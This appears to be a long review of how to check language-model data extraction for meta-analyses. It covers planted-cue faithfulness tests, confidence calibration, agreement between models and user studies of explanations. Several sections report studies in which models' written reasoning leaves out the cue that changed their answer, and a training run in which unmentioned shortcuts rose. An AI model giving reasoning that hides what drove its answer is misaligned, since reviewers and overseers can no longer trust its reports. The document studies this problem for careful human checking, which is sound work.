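For the 12-week mean change, the list of other values would contain -3.8 and its 24-week heading, which a reviewer can check quickly. The form would have no field for what the model consulted, considered or double-checked. The model can still reason at length, which improves performance on complex tasks, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). The team can store that text for whoever maintains the prompts without showing it to the reviewer.

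### How researchers test written reasoning

A reviewer cannot check "I consulted the flow diagram", but researchers can test how far to believe such statements in general. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a planted cue that favours a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue favours.
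4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the cue.

A team could have the model extract data from the same trial report with and without a note that an earlier reviewer had entered -3.8. If the note changed the model's entry from -4.2 to -3.8, but the model cited only the results table, its written reason would omit the note that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that text suggesting an answer changed which answer models chose, but the models' reasoning never mentioned that text. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. They argued that if the answer stayed the same, the model had produced the reasoning after settling on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that Lanham and colleagues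 based their conclusions about model size on a single family of models.

Those studies predate reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. They still omit many cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

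The largest of these studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six types of cue that each pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used did little to predict its rate.

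The results also depended on how Young counted an acknowledgement. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Planted cue | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases then panel |
|---|---|---|
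| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks near the bottom by one method and at the top by the other. Models apparently often mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as their reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Absolute rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

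A reviewer is more likely to see a model's answer than the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model's wrong answer matched a cue, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to that cue. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained them, although its reasoning did in 93.0% of cases. The search was crude, since words such as "source" and "evaluation" counted as acknowledgements. Even so, a reason shown beside an extracted entry may omit something that the model's reasoning contains.

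Commercial models have a similar problem with medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming a wrong option to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. All three models are now out of date, and a hint stating that "the correct answer is option B" is more like an instruction than like anything in a trial report.

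### Cues inside documents

In data extraction, misleading information is more likely to come from the documents than from a user's hint. An abstract may stress a favourable result, or a folder may contain an earlier draft of the form. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in the user's message with identical text returned by a software tool. The cues concerned the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. Some stated the preference outright, while others required the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

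All 15 models stated a decision to follow the preference less often when the cue came from the tool. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues calculate how often a cue affects an answer without any such statement:

unstated use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those with reasoning that states it)

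If half of all answers follow a cue, and the reasoning states this for 40% of those answers, then 30% of all answers follow the cue without a statement. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated use between cues in the user's message and cues from the tool on seven of the 15 models, though on Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because unstated use rose for cues in the user's message. Political preferences are very different from standard errors, so these rates do not carry over to trial data. But a review team should not count on the model's written reasons to show when a stray document influenced an entry.

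Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind in which the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Doubts about the tests

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the planted cue. It also warns that keyword searches can mislead, since a model may mention the cue only in a final check, after reaching its answer by other means. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) therefore counts only statements that the model used the cue. Planted cues are best at exposing reasoning that omits something that changed the answer. They are a poor guide to whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

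Other researchers remove what a model's explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the steps of the models' reasoning and found that the answer changed for about 10% of them.

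These low figures do not prove that the reasons were false, because a model may use several signs of the same disease and still give the same answer after one is removed, as with the two mentions of "120 randomised". Bolla and colleagues' score also does not allow for answers that would have changed if the same question had simply been repeated. This may help explain why less consistent answers scored as more faithful, and why wrong answers scored higher than right ones (0.398 against 0.212).

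### Using an argument whatever its source

A good reply to all these experiments is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who or what produced it, so a reviewer can use a sound argument and ignore how the model reached its answer.

For derived values, reviewers can largely check the model's written reason as an argument, even if it doesn't describe how the model got the value. Suppose the model recalled 6.5 from a published meta-analysis and invented the calculation afterwards. The reason would be unfaithful, but the calculation would still hold. Its few premises are all in the trial report or the review's protocol, and together they allow only one answer.

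Selective quotation weakens the reply even here. Suppose a footnote to the table reads "12-week data were missing for six participants in the drug arm". The sample size should then be 112 and the standard deviation 6.3. The quoted sentence giving 118 is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the argument is unsound because 118 is the wrong sample size for this result. The reviewer can discover this only from text that the model did not quote. If the model were required to list other candidate values, it might include 112, but it could also leave it out.

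Judgements are harder to check because the same facts can support more than one conclusion. For allocation concealment, a model could write, "Staff used sealed opaque envelopes, so they could not foresee the next assignment. Concealed: yes." It could also write, "The article does not state that the envelopes were numbered, so staff could have opened them out of order. Concealed: unclear." Both answers describe the article accurately but apply different criteria, and only the review team can choose which criteria to use.

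Models also give different reasons for the same answer. Pairs of models in Bolla and colleagues' study gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of the difference may be in wording, since the concepts cited in repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

How much a persuasive argument should reassure a reviewer depends on how easily the model could have written one for a wrong entry:

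odds after reading = odds before × P(such an argument if the entry is right) / P(such an argument if it is wrong)

Suppose nine entries in ten are right, so the odds that a given entry is right are 9 to 1. If the model can produce a persuasive argument for 95% of right entries and 90% of wrong ones, reading such an argument raises the odds only to 9.5 to 1. If the reviewer instead checks a calculation against the report, and 95% of right entries and 5% of wrong ones would pass, a pass raises the odds to 171 to 1.

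For items that require judgement, such as whether allocation was concealed, the team can set the criterion before extraction and ask the model to quote every passage about allocation, whether it supports "yes" or "no". This request would cover a sentence reporting that staff at one hospital opened envelopes early, while a request to justify "yes" would not. The reviewer still has to search the methods section for passages the model missed.

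## Confidence signals

Passages and written reasons help a reviewer judge one entry at a time. But a review of 50 trials with 133 columns has 6,650 entries, so the reviewer also has to decide which to check first. A confidence signal is an estimate, given as a number or flag, of how likely a value is to be right. Reviewers can use it to decide whether an entry is risky enough to be worth checking.

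### How software produces the signals

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in a value. Suppose the model writes -4.2 as four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.80, 0.99 and 0.90. The probability of the whole string is their product, 0.71. Longer values have lower products, so many systems average the logarithms instead:

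exp[(ln 0.99 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.99 + ln 0.90) / 4] = 0.92

Both numbers measure how predictable the characters were to the model, not whether the value is right. Kumar (2026) warns in *Beyond Logprobs* that a model can copy a number garbled by text recognition and still give every character a high probability.

The prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a word such as "high". This stated confidence is not based on the model's past accuracy. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated pipeline for systematic reviews, calls its model-written scores uncalibrated and uses them only to decide what to check first.

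Agreement across repeated runs is a confidence signal that doesn't require the model to state how confident it is. The software sends the same prompt several times and calculates the share of runs that return the most common value. If four runs give -4.2 and one gives -3.8, the score is 0.8. Runs can differ because the software usually selects each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

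Software can also compare answers from different models, or have a second reader check the cited page and mark whether it finds the same value there, as the verifier in EviSearch does. Comparing only two answers gives a simple flag, not a graded score.

### Calibration and ranking

A signal is well calibrated if its numbers match the results, so that about 90% of the values with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts values into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of values in each band:

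calibration error = Σ (values in band / all values) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

A signal ranks well if wrong values get lower scores than right ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

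A signal can have either property without the other. Suppose eight of ten values are right and two are wrong.

| Signal | Score of the 8 right values | Score of the 2 wrong values | Calibration error, one band | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 each | 0.80 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 each | 0.97 each | 0.19 | 1 |

Signal A correctly predicts two errors in ten but doesn't show where they are. Signal B ranks both errors first for review, but a reviewer who took the 0.97 score literally would leave them unchecked. A ranking is enough to decide what to check first, but deciding what to leave unchecked also requires an estimate of how many errors would remain.

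Kumar compared several confidence signals on a test set of 267 fields that GPT-4o, a now outdated model, had extracted from business invoices. About a quarter of the fields were wrong.

| Signal | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained classifier combining 40 measurements | 0.928 | 0.199 |
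| The same classifier after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

The score from five runs was much better calibrated than token probability but only slightly better at ranking errors. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three simple signals would have accepted almost every field. The classifier also used the quality of the text recognition, the position of the value on the page, and whether a second, differently worded prompt produced the same value. Recalibration replaces each score with the proportion of correct answers among checked examples with similar scores. It removed most of the calibration error but largely kept the scores in the same order, so the ranking of errors barely changed.

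Trained scores may not transfer to new kinds of document. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) trained one score for the extracted value and another for the region of the page shown as its source. The value score had an AUC of 0.940 on documents like those used in training, but only 0.611 and 0.783 on two unfamiliar kinds of form. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms raised the AUC of the source score from 0.641 to 0.905 on one kind and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

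Harikrishnan and colleagues also describe a case where both measures were excellent but the signal was nearly useless. One version of their system found the right region for only about one field in fifty. Its source score had an AUC of 0.980 and a calibration error of 0.006 because the system rated almost every region as probably wrong. A reviewer would have had to check 99% of the fields. A review team therefore also needs to know, for any cut-off, what share of values pass it and what share of those are right.

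### Agreement between models

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025) used two models to imitate a pair of human reviewers. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from early 2024 and long superseded, separately extracted 23 items from each publication of a prostate cancer trial. The researchers developed the prompts on five publications and tested them on 17 others, which gave 391 pairs of answers.

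GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on 342 pairs (87%), and 94% of the shared answers were right. On the 49 pairs where they differed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to check an entry. But about 20 of the agreed answers were wrong, which is more than 40% of each model's errors, and a reviewer who checked only the disagreements would have missed them.

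These shared errors were far more common than they would be by chance. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on about 11% of items and Claude 3 Opus on about 10%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of items, or roughly four of the 391. Nearly all the shared errors were omissions, since the agreed answers had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.92. Two models seldom invent the same number, but when both miss one, they both return "not reported", which software counts as agreement.

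The researchers then showed each model the other's answer to the 49 disputed items and asked it to reconsider. The models came to agree on 25, and 76% of those answers were right. On the remaining 24, GPT-4-turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 45%. Agreement reached after this exchange was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between models that had not seen each other's answers. If software records only the final agreement, the reviewer can't tell which kind it was.

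The rule for matching answers also affects the confidence signal. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, had four models extract details of brain stimulation from 67 registry records of Parkinson's disease trials. The models gave identical wording for the target brain region only 48.6% of the time. When the researchers treated "M1" and "primary motor cortex" as the same answer, agreement rose to 93.9% on the trials that named a target. A review queue based on exact wording would have sent many correct answers for checking.

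All four models misclassified one of these trials as non-invasive, although it combined non-invasive stimulation with electrodes implanted in the brain. Each model also quoted the sentence that named the implanted treatment, so a reviewer who read the quotation could have caught the error. Comparing the models could not have exposed it, because they agreed completely on this item across the whole set.

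### Agreement across repeated runs

In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) repeated each extraction ten times. The team, mainly from the UK Health Security Agency, used Llama 3-70B, an older model that runs on the agency's own computers. The articles they extracted data from evaluated measures against COVID-19, such as testing and distancing, and included randomised trials, interview studies and mathematical models.

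Across 116 fields from 16 studies, the most common answer made up a mean of 71% of the ten answers for each field. Accuracy was assessed on a larger set of 24 studies, and an imperfect answer counted as acceptable if a human reviewer might reasonably have made the same mistake.

| Item | Agreement across ten runs | Fully accurate | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 0.94 | 71% | 90% |
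| Objective | 0.86 | 79% | 92% |
| Setting | 0.86 | 71% | 92% |
| Time period | 0.69 | 29% | 54% |
| Participants | 0.61 | 24% | 67% |
| Outcomes | 0.55 | 4% | 50% |
| Interventions | 0.52 | 17% | 46% |

Items with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate, so a few repeated runs could help a team identify columns that need closer checking. The table does not show whether agreement separates right entries from wrong ones within a column. Changes in wording counted as disagreement, which lowers the scores for items that need long descriptions. All ten runs gave identical answers for the control groups in two randomised trials, but the answers assessed for accuracy contained a minor error in one trial and a major error in the other.

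A more recent test used data closer to what a meta-analysis needs. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash and a customised version of Gemma 4 together to extract survival times and response rates from 30 cancer trials. The system proposed a value, then reread the article and corrected the value over three rounds. An entry got the label "high" if every round gave the same number, the article clearly linked it to the right group of patients, and it needed no calculation. Less consistent entries got "medium" or "low". An entry counted as right only if the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval matched the article.

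| Label | Entries | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 (90.4%) | 71 |
| Medium or low | 63 | 20 (31.7%) | 43 |

An entry in the lower group was about seven times as likely to be wrong as one labelled "high". Yet 71 of the 114 errors (62%) were labelled "high", because most entries were. Correcting every error among the 63 entries in the lower group would raise accuracy from 85.8% to 91.2%.

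Ren and colleagues report a higher figure, about 97%, because they also flag entries marked "high" that come from blurred figures or articles with several versions of the results. They attribute 50 of the 71 errors to such sources. The paper does not report how many correct entries carry the same flag, so the workload behind the 97% is unknown. The rounds are also not independent readings, because each one starts from the previous answer.

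### Errors that every run repeats

Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary, which exposes occasional slips but not consistent misreadings. If a model has a 10% chance of entering -3.8 instead of -4.2 on each run, the chance that five independent runs all return -3.8 is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the model enters the standard error, 0.6, as the SD in 95% of runs, the chance that all five return 0.6 and give the wrong SD a perfect agreement score is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

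A rule like the one Ren and colleagues use could even favour the wrong entry. The correct SD, 6.5, has to be calculated, so it could never get the label "high". The wrong value, 0.6, is printed in the table, so it could get that label if the system copied it in every round.

Using a second model helps only if it is likely to make different mistakes. Both models may have learned to read a number after "±" as an SD. A vague column definition, or a table that lost its "SE" heading during text conversion, can also mislead both. Ahuja and colleagues' two extraction agents read the article in different ways, which removes some shared causes of error, but they use the same model. Comparing the SD with those of the other trials, as Kanellopoulou and colleagues advise, is a better test for an SE mistaken for an SD because it does not depend on how any model read the table.

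### The review queue in EviSearch

EviSearch turns two of these signals into a queue for human review. A cell enters the queue if the two extraction agents disagree or if the verifier does not reproduce the value. The queue contains 15.6% of all cells and 40% of the errors, and 27% of the cells in it are wrong. Ahuja and colleagues do not give the error rate outside the queue, but it follows approximately from these figures:

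1. Wrong cells in the queue: 0.156 × 0.27 = 4.2% of all cells.
2. All wrong cells: 4.2% / 0.40 = 10.5% of all cells.
3. Wrong cells outside the queue: 10.5% − 4.2% = 6.3% of all cells.
4. Error rate outside the queue: 6.3% / 84.4% = 7.5%.

For 1,000 cells, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | In the queue | Outside the queue | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 42 | 63 | 105 |
| Right | 114 | 781 | 895 |
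| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

A flagged cell is more than three and a half times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flagged cells are a sensible place to start. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, since it lowers the chance of an error only from 10.5% to 7.5%. In a single trial with 133 columns, about 21 cells would be flagged, 5 or 6 of them wrong, and about 8 errors would remain among the other 112 cells.

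Correcting the cells in the queue raises the accuracy score from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells raises it to 93.00%. The starting score is only 8.3 percentage points below 100%, even though 10.5% of cells have errors, because partly correct cells get partial credit. The best simple alternative is to use the search agent alone, which is slightly more accurate than the full system, and review 15.6% of its cells at random. That would give 93.47%, which is 1.75 percentage points lower than with the queue.

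All these figures assume that the reviewer fixes every error they see. If the reviewer fixed only 70% of the errors in the queue, the score would reach about 94.2%. About 73% of the queued cells are already right, and if the reviewer also wrongly changed 5% of those, the score would fall to about 93.6%. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound, not a measurement of what reviewers achieve.

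Many of the remaining errors are values that both agents missed. If the reviewer also checks every cell that both agents left empty, the score rises to 98.04%, which removes more than half of the remaining shortfall. But the reviewer then has to check 63.4% of the table. How much work the queue saves therefore depends largely on how many missed values a team will accept.

### What a reviewer can check

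A reviewer cannot use the trial report to check a single confidence score. If the software shows -4.2 with a confidence of 0.93, the reviewer can check -4.2 against the report, but not 0.93. Even if -4.2 is wrong, the score may still be accurate, because about 7% of values with that score should be wrong.

A team can test a confidence cut-off, such as 0.9, by checking a random sample of the values that scored above it against the trial reports and counting the errors. This estimates the error rate among the values the team plans to leave unchecked, though the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. The people who check the sample should not see the scores, which might influence their judgement.

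The sample has to cover each kind of value. Suppose 200 values pass the cut-off and 95% are right. If 190 are participant numbers, two of them wrong, and ten are SDs, eight of them wrong, the overall figure doesn't show that most of the SDs are wrong. A simple random sample of 40 values would include only two SDs on average. Sampling each important column separately avoids this problem. The results from *VERDICT* also suggest repeating the test when the type of document changes, and a new model or prompt is an equally good reason to repeat it.

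When extractions disagree, showing the competing answers gives a reviewer more concrete information than a score. If the software flags an entry as "-4.2 or -3.8" and shows the two source cells, the reviewer can check the column headings to see which value is correct. A score of 0.5 for the same entry would show that the value is in doubt, but not why. EviSearch shows the agents' candidate values alongside the verifier's reading.

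### How people respond to displays of uncertainty

The level of detail in a display can change how people verify answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and could open the links in each answer or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays:

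- No information about uncertainty.
- One bar for the whole answer, based on a percentage that the model stated.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Words shaded red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less probable words.

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI to 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% without any uncertainty information. The diagram reduced checking but did not raise agreement. With it, people opened links for 31.8% of questions rather than 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7% rather than 34.2%. The single bar had no significant effect on agreement or checking. Both the bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers.

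No display significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single bar to 65.7% without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people with the diagram may have used it instead of checking elsewhere. The size of the drop in checking is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The reported link-opening rates with the diagram are 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average 31.8%.

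The experiment differs from data extraction in important ways. Many participants found the questions too hard even when they did check, while a reviewer has the trial report at hand and usually knows how to read it. The researchers also chose not to calibrate the model's scores, and calibrated scores might have led to different behaviour. Still, the diagram's effect on checking is a reason to be cautious about showing a percentage beside every step of an extraction. Word shading could also give false reassurance about the misread standard error, because a model that copies 0.6 from the table may assign each character a high probability and leave the wrong value almost unshaded.

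## Whether explanations improve checking or only raise acceptance

In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them more accurate. Other kinds of explanation can have the same effect. To find out whether an explanation helps a reviewer, researchers have to measure several easily confused outcomes, including agreement with the AI and accuracy.

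### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behavior, measured by how often the person accepts the system's answers. Accuracy is how often the decision to accept or reject is right. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

Let m be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that people reject. Then

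accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b

acceptance = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − b)

surviving errors = (1 − m) × (1 − b)

Suppose 90 of 100 extracted values are right. A reviewer who accepts all of them is 90% accurate and leaves ten errors in the review. A second reviewer who rejects eight of the ten wrong values, but also ten of the right ones, is only 88% accurate but leaves just two errors. Experiments therefore have to report accuracy separately for right and wrong values. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept values will raise accuracy on the right ones and lower it on the wrong ones, and if most values are right, the overall average will hide the drop.

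In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI model's two leading candidate answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. A pooled average of about 10 points would hide this difference. If the same is true of data extraction, showing reviewers two competing values without their source cells will do little to help them catch errors.

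### The CSIRO experiment

The experiment closest to data extraction comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The form had five fields: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

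The model, GPT-OSS-20B, filled in all 15 cells correctly. To create errors, the researchers asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, one wrong answer gave the study's location as "Alberta, Canada" instead of Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

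Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of supporting material:

- The full article as a searchable PDF.
- Three paragraphs from the article, chosen by BM25 for the words they shared with the field name and the answer.
- An explanation of the answer written by GPT-OSS-20B.

People in the second and third groups could not open the article.

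| Average result | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct decision | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
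| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right, so it accepted some wrong ones. Comparing only accuracy and time would miss this, because the explanation nearly halved the time and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

We can estimate how each group did on right and wrong answers from its accuracy and acceptance figures. Subtracting the second formula above from the first gives accuracy − acceptance = (1 − m) × (2b − 1), which we can solve for b using m = 0.7.

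| Estimate | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Surviving errors per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

People who read the explanation missed about three in five of the errors. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly on wrong answers, the explanation group did much worse than the other two. The passages group caught about as many errors as the PDF group and took less than three-quarters as long, but it rejected more right answers. Rejecting a right answer is a smaller problem for a review team than missing an error, because a reviewer who doubts a value can check it against the trial report.

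Seeing the explanation increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but they trusted the explanation itself no more than other groups trusted the PDF or the passages. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57), while trust in the supporting material had almost no relation to acceptance (0.06). Irons and colleagues suggest a cycle in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI must be accurate and then check less carefully, but the correlation doesn't establish whether trust or acceptance comes first.

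In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also depended on the type of field. The three groups were about equally accurate on the location and the technology, which have short answers. The other three fields needed a list or a summary, and here the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also somewhat more accurate than the passages group, though this difference could be chance. On these complex fields, the explanation group accepted far more answers than the other groups, and the passages group accepted the fewest. A possible reason for the passages group's low acceptance is that three paragraphs did not always contain everything a summary depends on, and people preferred to reject answers they could not confirm.

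Part of the explanation's effect may come from how the researchers presented it. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they prompted the model to justify the answer, although for some wrong answers it explained the mistake instead. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent verdict. A second model that actually checked each entry might mislead people less.

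The texts were news articles for general readers, and the supporting passages probably helped more with the planted errors than they would with real ones. The planted "Alberta, Canada" appears nowhere in an article about Scotland, so any paragraph about the study's location shows the error. A wrong value from a trial report usually comes from somewhere in the report, so a search that includes the value can return a passage that seems to confirm it. None of the planted errors was a blank cell. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material, so the results describe only people who looked at it.

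### Highlights that speed up acceptance

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights inside a model's written reasoning. Their prompt, highlighted chain of thought, has the model repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever they appear in its answer. Matching colours let readers trace each statement back to the question.

The researchers recruited 63 students and gave each ten answers to judge as correct or incorrect. The answers came from 2024 models and covered arithmetic problems and questions about short texts. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Participants had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper.

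| Average result | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, people worked about a quarter faster and recognised more of the right answers, but they caught far fewer of the wrong ones. In one question that misled them, a text about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two and answered "two". In another, it highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights did not draw attention to the omission or the miscalculation.

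The scoring may exaggerate the difference. The researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect" when someone ran out of time. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would count as a caught error if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right, which would produce the same pattern as in the table.

The results also varied widely between participants. The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the loss is roughly two and a half times its standard error, while the gain is smaller than its standard error.

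### Surviving errors when most answers are right

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights are still worthwhile because models are usually right. Using the accuracy formula above, they estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points across 17 sets of questions.

The same calculation can use a model accuracy of 91%, which is close to the score of Ahuja and colleagues' full extraction system. The result is only an illustration, because the rates for a and b come from mathematics and reading questions.

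| Per 100 answers, 91 of them right | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78.2** | **81.8** |
| Right answers rejected | 19.3 | 14.1 |
| **Surviving errors** | **2.5** | **4.1** |

Highlights would add between three and four correct decisions per 100 answers, but the number of errors left in the data would rise by more than 60%.

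Whether highlights raise overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. They break even when the gain on right answers equals the loss on wrong ones:

m × (84.48 − 78.82) = (1 − m) × (72.21 − 54.83)

5.66m = 17.38 × (1 − m)

m = 17.38 / 23.04 = 0.75

Highlights improve people's decisions on average when model accuracy is above about 75%, and worsen them when it is below that. Consistent with this, the researchers' own estimates of the effect are negative for a spatial reasoning test on which the models with highlights were right only 59% to 72% of the time. As models improve, highlights will look more successful by this measure. But at any level of model accuracy, people with highlights accept 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for people without them, so about 1.6 times as many errors get through.

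Overall accuracy is the wrong target for a reviewer because it gives rejecting a correct value the same weight as accepting a wrong one. With a model that is right 91% of the time, a person who accepted every value without reading it would make 91 correct decisions per 100, more than either group in the table, but would catch no errors. Rejecting a correct value means the reviewer looks at the trial report again, whereas accepting a wrong one puts it into the meta-analysis, where a single standard error entered as a standard deviation can dominate the result.

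A team can weigh the time highlights save against the extra errors they let through. Over 100 entries, highlights would save 25 minutes of checking. They would also prevent about five needless rejections, saving another 10 minutes if each took two minutes to resolve. But checkers would miss about 1.6 more errors. Highlights would therefore be worth using only if missing an error were less harmful than losing about 23 minutes of work, and missing an error that changes a pooled estimate is far more harmful than that.

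Real reviewers may behave differently from the students in the experiment. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, which gave the students a reason to stay alert. When only one entry in eleven is wrong, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of the errors, with or without highlights.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

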